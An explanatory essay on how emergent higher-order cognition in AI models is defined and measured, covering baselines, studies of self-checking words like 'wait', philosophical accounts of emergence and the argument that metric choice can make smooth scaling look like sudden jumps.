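# Measuring emergent higher-order cognition in AI systems: metrics, baselines and the definition of emergence

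## What has to be measured, and against what

In AI research, emergence is the appearance in a system of something new relative to a stated comparison, such as a smaller system, an earlier stage of training, or the system's individual parts. Much of the interest is now in higher-order cognitive functions, which direct, monitor or represent other thinking. These include planning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and theory of mind (working out what others believe, want or know). Researchers quite often report that an AI system has developed such a function although nobody designed it in. Testing such a report requires a measure of the function, a baseline (the result to expect if a named rival explanation were true) and a definition of "emergent" under which evidence could refute the claim.

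*SRPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good outputs), concludes that its model "develops 'self-verification' ability", meaning that it learns to check its own work. The researchers counted the responses in which the model used phrases of reflection, and found that self-reflection, correction and backtracking gradually became more frequent during training.

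That sentence claims that the model checks its work, that it did not do so before or nobody built it to, and that the change is "emergent". Each claim needs its own evidence. An increase in reflective phrases does not show that the model catches more mistakes, which has to be measured separately. Whether the habit is new depends on the baseline. The field also has several conflicting definitions of emergence, so a new habit may count as emergent under one and not another.

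### Models, training and tests

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters, often billions or trillions of numbers, determine how it calculates those probabilities. They start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to make the outputs its developers want more likely. In an explainer on emergent abilities, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that programmers specify only the learning procedure, so what a new model can do is "discovered, not designed". The claim that nobody built a model to check its own work is therefore true almost by default, just as nobody programmed its grammar, and means little on its own.

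Training comes in stages. Pre-training, the first and the one that takes the most computing power, teaches the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The pre-training loss is its average error at this, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens the usual formula is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it),

so a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text, and notes that it can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. (Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.) A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's performance and the resources that went into it. The best-known ones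 describe how the loss falls, smoothly and predictably, as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Scores on particular tasks, as CSET observes, are choppier.

Post-training follows pre-training and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. Some developers add a "mid-training" stage between the two, using specially chosen data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point during this process, and researchers can compare checkpoints to find when a behaviour appears. A seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. Repeating the run with several seeds shows whether the timing of the behaviour depends on those choices.

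Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and use a metric to turn its outputs into a score. The prompt is the text the model receives as input. It may contain the question alone or solved examples followed by the question. Including examples is called "few-shot" prompting, and it doesn't change the model's parameters.

Many current systems also act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. An AI agent of this kind consists of a language model and a harness, the code that writes the prompts, calls the tools and repeats the cycle. The agent's behavioural log records, in order, what it wrote and did, including reasoning text, tool calls and messages. If the log shows an agent re-running its tests before it submits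 a program, the checking may come from the model or from a line of code in the harness that requires it every time.

### Where the word "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "wait", the most visible sign of self-checking, through the training histories of openly released models. They had 120 models and checkpoints solve problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and counted how often the word occurred per thousand tokens.

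If reinforcement learning taught models to write "wait", the word should turn up when a model that lacks it goes through reinforcement learning. It almost never did. In 18 runs that started from pre-trained models without the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of them the word stayed below 0.05 per thousand tokens, the threshold the researchers had set for near-absence. One model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, went from 10.8% to 91.4% correct while writing "wait" four times in almost 2.4 million tokens. (The starting score is low partly because of the prompt format, so the gain probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned.)

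The word came from training data instead. Of 14 models that lacked it before fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, 13 used it afterwards. OLMo-3, whose developers released every training stage, wrote it about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after pre-training and 4.03 times after mid-training, which included such reasoning in its data. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. Whether the behavior counts as new therefore depends on the baseline. OLMo-3's use of the word more than doubled during reinforcement learning, but it had already risen from almost zero during mid-training, with no reinforcement learning involved.

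The most famous case looks similar. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reflection appeared in its model R1-Zero through reinforcement learning, which became known as the "aha moment". *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested R1-Zero's base model on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero did so more often, but the extra reflection did not necessarily come with higher accuracy.

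Does a model that writes "wait" check anything? Kou and colleagues took correct partial solutions, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error in it, let the model continue both versions, and recorded whether a word of revision appeared within two sentences. The hit rate HR is the share of faulty versions that draw such a word, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of correct versions that do. From these they computed two standard quantities of signal detection theory:

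d′ = z(HR) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)],

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the word separates errors from correct steps better; a lower c means that the model writes it more readily, error or no error. Suppose a quiet model objects to 60% of errors and 10% of correct steps, while a nervous one objects to 90% and 60%. The nervous model catches more errors, yet its d′ is about 1.0 against the quiet model's 1.5, because so many of its objections are empty.

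In OLMo-3, reinforcement learning made "wait" more sensitive to errors, but it also made the model readier to say the word whether or not there was an error. The greater sensitivity is evidence of better checking. A count of "wait" could not have shown this, since more false alarms would also raise the count. However, the experimenters supplied the errors in this test, and the claim was about the model's *own* work. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) distinguishes self-reflection from "situational" reflection, in which a model examines reasoning from another source. It found reflection throughout pre-training, before any reinforcement learning.

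The prompt also affects the measurement. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 17.1 times per thousand tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 0.22 times per thousand on MMLU-Pro, a broader test that came with a few-shot prompt. Someone who ran only MMLU-Pro would have concluded that the model rarely writes "wait".

### What people mean by "emergent"

AI researchers use "emergent" in at least five senses. In the first, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, usually after a jump, meaning a sharp rise in a score as model size, data or training time grows. This sense goes back to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) finds it the most common in the academic literature. In the second, an ability is emergent if nobody predicted it. The *International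 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent capabilities as ones that "arise unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict". In the third, an ability is emergent if the model was not trained for it. For the fourth, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes reserving the word for success that comes with a new internal organisation, one that a few summary variables can describe without the detail of individual weights. For the fifth, *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) would require that a system's parts together carry information about an outcome that none of them carries alone.

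Self-checking can count as emergent under one definition but not another. *Logic-RL* (2025) looked for a sudden "aha moment" during reinforcement learning. Reflection and verification were present by the tenth training step, and the words that mark them grew steadily more frequent. The paper reports that no one had explicitly put these behaviours in the training corpus. They were therefore emergent in the sense that they were not trained for, but not in the sense that they appeared abruptly. The word counts do not show how the model is organised internally.

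Showing that a model was "not trained for" a behaviour is harder than it looks, because the reinforcement learning data are only the last data the model saw. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, argue that a proof would have to show that nothing in the training data could have been the basis for the behaviour. This is impossible for commercial models with undisclosed data, and they knew of no adequate method for open ones. Kou and colleagues offer partial evidence, since they can tie the arrival of "wait" to a stage of training, though not to particular examples. Rogers and Luccioni also consider a weaker reading, on which a property is emergent if the developers did not know they had trained the model for it. They remark that training a language model would then be a very expensive way for developers to find out what is on the Web.

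Some uses of "emergent" contradict each other. *SRPO* describes reflection as emerging because it grew during reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) calls self-reflection emergent because it develops during pre-training and does not depend on reinforcement learning alone. Rogers and Luccioni had already noticed that some researchers use "emergent" for what a model was not trained to do, while others use it for what the model learned from its pre-training data. Berti and colleagues suggest that the definitions they survey disagree less about what emergence is than about where to look for it. That seems too generous for these two uses, which would classify the same ability in opposite ways.

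Another sense of "emergent" is too broad to distinguish some abilities from others. CSET notes that if the word means hard to foresee from the parts, as it does in the study of ant colonies or markets, every ability of a neural network qualifies.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deep learning, offers a more useful approach. It treats emergence as a hypothesis about a sequence of models, Mₛ, and one specified observable. The index s can stand for size, training time, variety of data or something else. For the claim about self-checking, s might be the number of reinforcement learning steps and the observable might be d′. Somebody else might choose the stage of training and how often the model writes "wait". Both choices are legitimate, and writing them down makes it clear that they are different claims.

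### Why the answer matters

Developers and regulators want warning of hazardous abilities. CSET gave the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would be harder to handle than if the ability arrived predictably. Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its skill at such attacks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

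It is less clear whether Mythos Preview's improvement was abrupt. In the model's system card, Anthropic (2026) reported a "striking leap" over its previous best model on many benchmarks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026), which had tracked the cyber abilities of AI since 2023, also found a step up, but performance in the field was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, while Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. The distinction matters to people planning defences because they can expect further gains when abilities are already rising that fast, even if no one knows the size of the next step, but they would have no warning of an ability that jumped from nothing.

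The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. Kaplan recounts that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested addressing the problem with shared limits for laboratories, defined partly by pre-training loss. Each laboratory would keep its models below the next limit until its methods for understanding and monitoring them reached a stated level. Kaplan welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. The rise of "wait" in OLMo-3 from about 5 to 12.7 per thousand tokens happened entirely during reinforcement learning. A limit on pre-training loss alone would have missed this change, and would miss any hazardous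 ability that developed the same way.

Researchers who study minds want to know how well a score measures the capacity it is named after, which psychologists call construct validity. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that many benchmarks lack it, in part because models can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Rogers and Luccioni describe a 2023 study that checked newly written theory-of-mind problems against public web data, tested GPT-4 on them, and credited the model with "a very advanced theory of mind". At least two later studies came to the opposite conclusion. Rogers and Luccioni argue that "new" questions may still closely resemble something in the training data, and that researchers had no method for comparing the two beyond a search for trivial exact matches.

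## Emergence in philosophy and the science of complex systems

The most common sense of "emergent" in AI research comes from a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, who took their general idea of emergence from physics. According to *Emergence* (2025), they described emergence as a quantitative change in a system that results in a qualitative change in its behaviour, and cited a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Anderson asked whether a scientist who knows the laws of the parts can work out the behaviour of the whole. Philosophers have since posed several more precise versions of that question, and experiments can help answer only some of them.

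### More is different

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including minds. He rejected the "constructionist" hypothesis that someone who knows those laws can reconstruct everything else from them.

His first example was ammonia, which chemists draw as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. Quantum mechanics forbids a small molecule to stay in this lopsided state, and the nitrogen tunnels back and forth through the hydrogens about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of the rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip. Living things make them with one handedness, and they keep it. The laws are symmetrical in every case, but a physicist who had studied only the smallest molecules would have wrongly expected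 sugar to flip too.

Anderson also pointed to superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance. Physicists had all the fundamental laws needed to explain it 30 years before anyone did. This is good evidence that the derivation was hard. But someone eventually explained superconductivity, so the case doesn't show that a whole can have properties that can't be derived from its parts.

### Weak and strong emergence

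Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it "are not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. (He repeated the definition in a 2006 book chapter, which is the usual citation.) He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what seeing red is like, and that the link between brains and experience therefore needs its own fundamental laws.

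No experiment is needed to reject strong emergence in a language model's behaviour. The parameters, the input, the random numbers used to pick tokens and the way the hardware rounds numbers together determine every output, so anyone with enough computing power can deduce the output by running the program. This applies to planning, self-checking and anything else that shows up in the model's output. It doesn't apply to consciousness, but a behavioural test couldn't settle whether a model is conscious either, because on Chalmers's view all the physical facts together leave that open. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) observes that scientists who speak of emergence almost always mean the weak kind, and that past movements with stronger-sounding claims produced no testable framework.

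*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the standard definition of weak emergence. The definition applies to a system made of many parts, with a rule that determines how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, "but only by simulation", meaning by applying the rule repeatedly. If the system is closed and has no randomness, the only external condition is its starting state.

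Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells invented by the mathematician John Conway. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies unless two or three were. One starting pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, spreads outwards and throws off debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau adds that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. For him, weak emergence depends on which derivations exist, regardless of what people know. Chalmers uses the same label for a phenomenon that is *unexpected* given the low-level rules, so his version depends on the observer.

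A claim of emergence in Bedau's sense can be tested by searching for a shortcut. He concedes that there is generally no proof that none exists, but finding one would refute the claim, and a long record of failed searches supports it. However, it is hard to say what counts as a shortcut. For example, one can run the Game of Life from thousands of random starts and measure how often a small moving pattern called a glider soon appears. This gives a law for the probability that a glider will appear from a new start, without simulating it. Bedau still counts the appearance of gliders as emergent, because people learned the law by watching simulations and did not derive it from the rule.

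Much the same is true of scaling laws. A scaling law can forecast a large model's loss, but only after someone has trained a series of smaller models. A good forecast therefore does not refute weak emergence. Refuting it would require deriving the loss from the learning rule and the data, which nobody has done for large models.

Weak emergence is also a broad category. Bedau accepts that a knife's power to slice bread may be weakly emergent from its molecules, and calls the property "the rule rather than the exception". If self-checking in a language model is weakly emergent, the model's arithmetic errors probably are too. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* narrows the definition by requiring that the large-scale states be compressible, so that a shorter description can replace the full list of parts. This excludes pure noise, which would otherwise qualify because nobody can derive it without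 simulation.

### New compared with what

Butterfield (2011), in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, takes emergence to be behaviour that is "novel and robust relative to some comparison class", and drops the requirement that it be hard to derive. Behaviour is novel, roughly, if it shows features absent from the comparison class or can't be defined in that class's terms. It is robust if it stays the same under various choices of the class or assumptions about it.

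His companion paper, *Less is Different* (2011), works through cases in which a theorem yields the new behaviour. In one, a roulette ball tends to stop late in the circle, with a probability density proportional to the distance from the start. If the first half of the wheel is red and the second half black, red comes up 25% of the time. If the wheel is instead divided into N equal arcs of alternating colour (N even, red first), the chance of red is ½ − 1/(2N), or 48.6% for 36 arcs. In the limit of infinitely many arcs, it is exactly one half for this or any other smooth bias. The fair odds are new, since nothing like them appears in the ball's own tendencies, and robust, since they don't depend on the particular bias, yet they follow by simple algebra. Butterfield stresses that only the approximate version, at finite N, exists in the physical world.

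The comparison class is what an experimenter calls a baseline. Butterfield describes two common choices. One is to compare a whole with its component parts, which for a language model could be single artificial neurons. The other is to compare systems along a sequence as some quantity grows, as Wei and colleagues did with model size. People who choose different baselines can seem to disagree when they don't. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* gives the example of heat. Physicists who say that thermodynamics reduces to the statistics of molecules and those who call melting emergent are both right, because the first group is comparing two theories of the same large system and the second is comparing many molecules with few.

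The robustness requirement is useful in AI, where researchers often report novelty against a single baseline. OLMo-3's habit of writing "wait" does not meet this requirement, because the habit appears new compared with the pre-trained model but not with the mid-trained one.

Butterfield admits that people can disagree about which comparison class to use, how much variation a feature must withstand to be robust, and which features are striking enough to count. His definition can therefore be tested only once the experimenter has settled these questions, preferably before seeing the results.

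### A description that still predicts

Krakauer and colleagues also start from physics, but they require more than novelty. They require at least a coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables with a few, and a shorter description of the system that still predicts its behavior. Neither requires a sudden change. Their model case is fluid dynamics, where an engineer can predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without knowing the position and momentum of any molecule.

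Coarse-graining can even improve prediction. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) cites work by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi on effective information, which measures how much a system's present state determines its next one when an experimenter sets the present state at random:

EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̄ⱼ).

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, n is the number of states, and p̄ⱼ is the average of pᵢⱼ over all i. For example, suppose a system with states A, B, C and D moves from A, B or C to any of those three with equal probability, and always stays at D once there. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. Merging A, B and C into one state leaves two states, each of which always persists, and raises the effective information to 1 bit. The calculation is far harder for a language model, because someone would first have to decide which of billions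 of variables to merge.

Beyond the minimum, Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold before anyone speaks of emergence:

- Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously into such an organisation, as water does when it freezes.
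- Compression: the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: it finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can build up the regularities in its data.
- Generalisation: what it acquired on one task helps it to solve different ones.

They also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, complex behaviour comes from large numbers of simple components following simple rules. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed, trained or selected its atoms to do that. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, absorb structure from a complex environment. These systems can also show emergence, as in flocking birds, but here a researcher has to describe both the large-scale property and the local mechanism that produces it.

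### Can behaviour alone show emergence?

From this Krakauer and colleagues build an argument against most claims of emergence in language models. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Training shapes every part of a model towards its behaviour, so a new ability may be there simply because training put it there.
2. A sharp jump in a score can come from the completion of a program whose other parts were already in place.
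3. So outward behaviour, however new or sudden, cannot by itself establish emergence.

The first premise is true, but "towards its behaviour" can mean two things. Developers may train a model on examples of the behaviour itself, as largely happened with "wait", or they may reward something else that the behaviour helps with. Reinforcement learning rewarded OLMo-3 for correct answers, and the model's use of "wait" became more sensitive to errors. In an old note appended to his paper, Chalmers suggests that a property is emergent when it is interesting and lies outside the designer's goals. His example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that overloads at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. On that view, the better error detection is plausibly emergent, but the mere use of the word probably isn't. The premise means that we can't presume emergence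 in trained systems, but it doesn't rule emergence out, as Krakauer and colleagues agree.

One example is enough to establish the second premise, because the premise is only about what *can* happen. A sorting program that is complete except for the loop that repeats its compare-and-swap step fails on almost every list, and adding the loop makes it sort every list.

But this example may involve emergence after all. Once the loop is in place, "it sorts the list" is a short description that predicts the output without reference to the code, which meets Krakauer and colleagues' minimum requirement. They do say that all engineered systems screen off detail like this, and that people rarely call such systems emergent because the behaviour was the aim of the design. So the example excludes emergence only if the first premise also holds. If training completed a program that nobody had aimed at, it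 would be much less clear that the jump was no evidence of emergence.

The conclusion is right about jumps but somewhat too strong about behaviour in general. For example, there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a model with a trillion parameters cannot store that many separate answers. If it correctly adds randomly chosen pairs without a calculator tool, its behaviour alone shows that it must contain some compressed method. One would have to look inside the model to find out whether that method is the one taught in schools or a collection of rules of thumb.

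Krakauer and colleagues also create a tension when they call folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, a successful coarse-grained theory. People built that theory by watching and talking to each other, with no knowledge of neurons. If "it believes the file is missing" reliably predicted what an AI agent would do in many new situations, it seems that this should count as at least some evidence.

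### The case for calling the abilities emergent

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He points out that a single artificial neuron is fully understood, since it adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function, while the abilities belong to the whole network. He sees no way to derive the abilities analytically from the neurons, or the neurons from the abilities, so he calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". He then adapts Bedau's test, replacing simulation with "realisation", and argues that the only way to discover what a network will be able to do is to train it.

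Havlík therefore doesn't see learning as a rival explanation to emergence, since it is the process by which the abilities emerge. He is also critical of defining emergence by a jump in ability between small and large models. If researchers had only ever built large models, they could not say which abilities small ones lack, but the abilities would still exist and have the same causes.

As part of his evidence that training is sensitive, Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as redrawing all the weights. This shows that nobody can foresee the exact network that training will produce, but its abilities may still be predictable. The smooth scaling laws that Havlík himself describes suggest that some large-scale properties barely depend on such details. "No analytical way" also describes the present state of knowledge, whereas Bedau's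 definition concerns whether a derivation exists. Havlík also relies on philosophers who doubt that even thermodynamics reduces to the physics of molecules, a reduction that *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* counts as a success.

Havlík may still be right that trained networks are weakly emergent systems. But every ability of every large network would then qualify as weakly emergent, so researchers could not use the label in a test to distinguish planning or self-monitoring from other abilities. Havlík could reply that he never intended the label for that purpose, since he is asking what kind of thing these networks are.

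### A glider, a calculator and a language model

The table applies the main definitions of emergence to a glider, a pocket calculator and a trained language model. A glider is a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Anderson offered an argument but no test, so the table has no row for him.

| Definition of emergence | Glider | Pocket calculator | Trained language model |
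|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: not deducible even in principle | No | No | No for behaviour; disputed for consciousness |
| Weak: derivable only by simulation | No for a lone glider; yes for gliders from most random starts | No: arithmetic gives the answer | Probably, though unproved |
| Novel and robust relative to a comparison class | Yes, against single cells, which never move | Yes against single transistors, no against another calculator | Depends on the baseline |
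| Predictive coarse-graining that nobody engineered | Yes | No: predictive, but engineered | Incomplete evidence |
| Interesting and outside the designer's goals | Yes | No | Depends on the ability and on whose goals count |

The lone glider is perhaps the best-known example of emergence, yet it does not meet the best-known definition of weak emergence, as Bedau, who proposed that definition, more or less acknowledges. Anyone who has checked four steps can predict, without further simulation, that the glider will have moved a million cells after four million steps. This predictability is also why the glider meets the definition of Krakauer and colleagues, which requires that a short description predict the behavior well. The two definitions therefore measure nearly opposite things. A researcher applying Bedau's checks that no shortcut from the rules exists, while one applying theirs looks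 for a shortcut at the higher level.

No entry in the language model's column is a plain "yes". Krakauer and colleagues find the evidence for the fourth row suggestive but incomplete, even for OthelloGPT, a small network that appears to have formed an internal representation of the board from lists of Othello moves.

### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also use the calculator to warn about the word "intelligence". Calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic, but they can't apply an idea from one problem to another. A good mathematician is often poor at arithmetic but can explain a great deal with a few ideas. Krakauer and colleagues therefore distinguish emergent capability, which concerns particular tasks, from emergent intelligence, the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little energy. In September 2025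 they judged that language models had at best shown emergent capability. Higher scores since then don't establish whether models have emergent intelligence, because that depends on how a system gets its results. Energy may not belong in the definition, though, since including it would make a machine less intelligent for running on inefficient chips.

Krakauer and colleagues' most testable point concerns instruction. They describe research in which monkeys and people learned two sets of paired symbols. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that let them infer which set applied. People who received a verbal explanation could form the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated anything like this in a language model. A fair test would compare the model's internal activity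 before and after an explanation in the prompt, without changing its parameters, because the researchers also measured activity in the brain.

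## Emergence as a jump in performance

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. This is the most common definition of emergence in AI. When scores are plotted against training computation, the curve for an emergent ability stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale, then climbs well above it. Wei, Tay and colleagues added that the climb could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

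### GPT-3's arithmetic

The best-known example, arithmetic in OpenAI's language model GPT-3, predates the definition. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), each model saw a few solved sums and then answered 2,000 random problems of each kind, with credit only if every digit was right. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and less than 10% of everything else. The largest solved every two-digit addition, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about 25% of the four-digit ones and 9–10% of the five-digit ones. Memorised answers explain little of this, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions and the model often made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1.

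Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* later described performance on multi-digit addition as flat and roughly random from 100 million to 13 billion parameters. That is a simplification, since the 13-billion-parameter model had some success with two-digit addition, but the improvement from there to the largest model was certainly steep.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases. Many came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks, and from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. A few of the cases involve higher-order cognition. In one, a model proposes an answer and then judges whether it is true, as a way to gauge the model's confidence. This method beat the usual ones only at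 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Wei and colleagues also sorted the BIG-Bench tasks by topic, and social reasoning and emotional understanding were among the five topics with the highest share of emergent tasks.

They warned that the size at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3, nearly three times as large, did not. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reported that three openly released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters solved between 98.5% and 100% of simple addition problems, so the 13-billion-parameter threshold seen in GPT-3 does not hold for addition in general.

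### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Their derivation starts from the loss. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls as a power law as its number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0.

The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so the chance of getting one token right is

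p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long, that the metric gives credit only if all of them are right, and that errors are independent of each other. Then

exact match ≈ p^L.

Another metric, token edit distance, counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Leaving aside missing and surplus tokens, it comes to

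edit distance ≈ L(1 − p).

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics behave as follows.

| Chance of one correct token, p | Loss per token | Exact match, p⁵ | Wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

For a five-token answer, raising per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But the first step adds 14 percentage points of exact match and the second adds 42. Exact match follows p^L, where L is the answer length in tokens. This curve is smooth, with no jump, but it stays almost flat near zero before turning upwards, and the flat stretch is longer for longer answers.

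Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors are not independent and that p is not constant. GPT-3's results support this. If the chance of getting each digit right were the same for long and short numbers, 80% accuracy on three-digit additions would imply about 75% on four-digit ones, but the model scored about 25%. This does not weaken the argument, which depends only on p rising smoothly with model size on any one task.

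Scaling laws can't settle the central question of whether p changes suddenly, because they describe the average loss over all kinds of text, and sums are a tiny part of that text. *From Approximation to Emergence* sets out a model in which a network acquires discrete skills, the most common first, and the total loss is the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. The network learns each skill all at once, but the total loss falls smoothly because there are so many skills. A smooth overall loss is therefore compatible with a sudden change in p on one task, so researchers have to measure performance on that task directly.

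### Scores of zero

A short test makes the flat stretch look flatter. A model with p = 0.25 gets a five-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, its chance of scoring zero is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. On 2,000 questions, the number in the GPT-3 test, the chance is still 14%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution: a test with n questions can't register an accuracy between zero and 1/n, so a weak ability looks like none.

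Error bars may not show how uncertain a score of zero is. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy a on n questions is √(a(1 − a)/n), which equals zero when a is zero. The graph then shows no uncertainty, although a score of zero out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3%. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites Bowyer and colleagues, who caution that such formulas can mislead on benchmarks with only a few hundred questions. Wei and colleagues reported emergence on BIG-Bench tasks including one on logical arguments that had 32 questions.

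Gaps between model sizes have a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to only four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Even a gradual improvement in performance between those two sizes would look like a jump.

### Testing the explanation

Their first test used those four models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. On answers of four or five digits, performance jumped when measured by exact match but improved steadily when measured by edit distance. They had scored the same outputs both ways, so the difference could only come from the metric. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model was right more often than chance.

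This is good evidence that the choice of metric can produce a jump on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the underlying improvement was smooth, because it is hard to judge the shape of a curve from four points. Edit distance also needs its own baseline. A model that has learned only that the answer should be a string of four or five digits will get roughly one digit in ten right by luck, so it will score better than a model that answers in words, even though neither can add.

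The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench. Its creators had devised an "emergence score" for finding sharp curves. If yᵢ is the score of the i-th model in order of size, then

emergence score = sign(i_max − i_min) × (y_max − y_min) / √median[(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²],

where i_max and i_min are the positions of the best and worst models. The formula divides the total change by the size of a typical step, and the sign is positive if the best model is larger than the worst. It rewards curves in which one step accounts for most of the change. Five models that score 1, 2, 1, 2 and 60% get an emergence score of 59. If they score 1, 16, 31, 46 and 60%, they get about 4, although the total improvement is the same.

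If the small models all score exactly zero, the typical step in the formula is zero and the emergence score is infinite. A test with too few questions can therefore inflate the score.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics produced high emergence scores. Because a high score only suggests emergence, they also used *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list Wei compiled by hand, which draws 67 of its entries from BIG-Bench and 51 from MMLU. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

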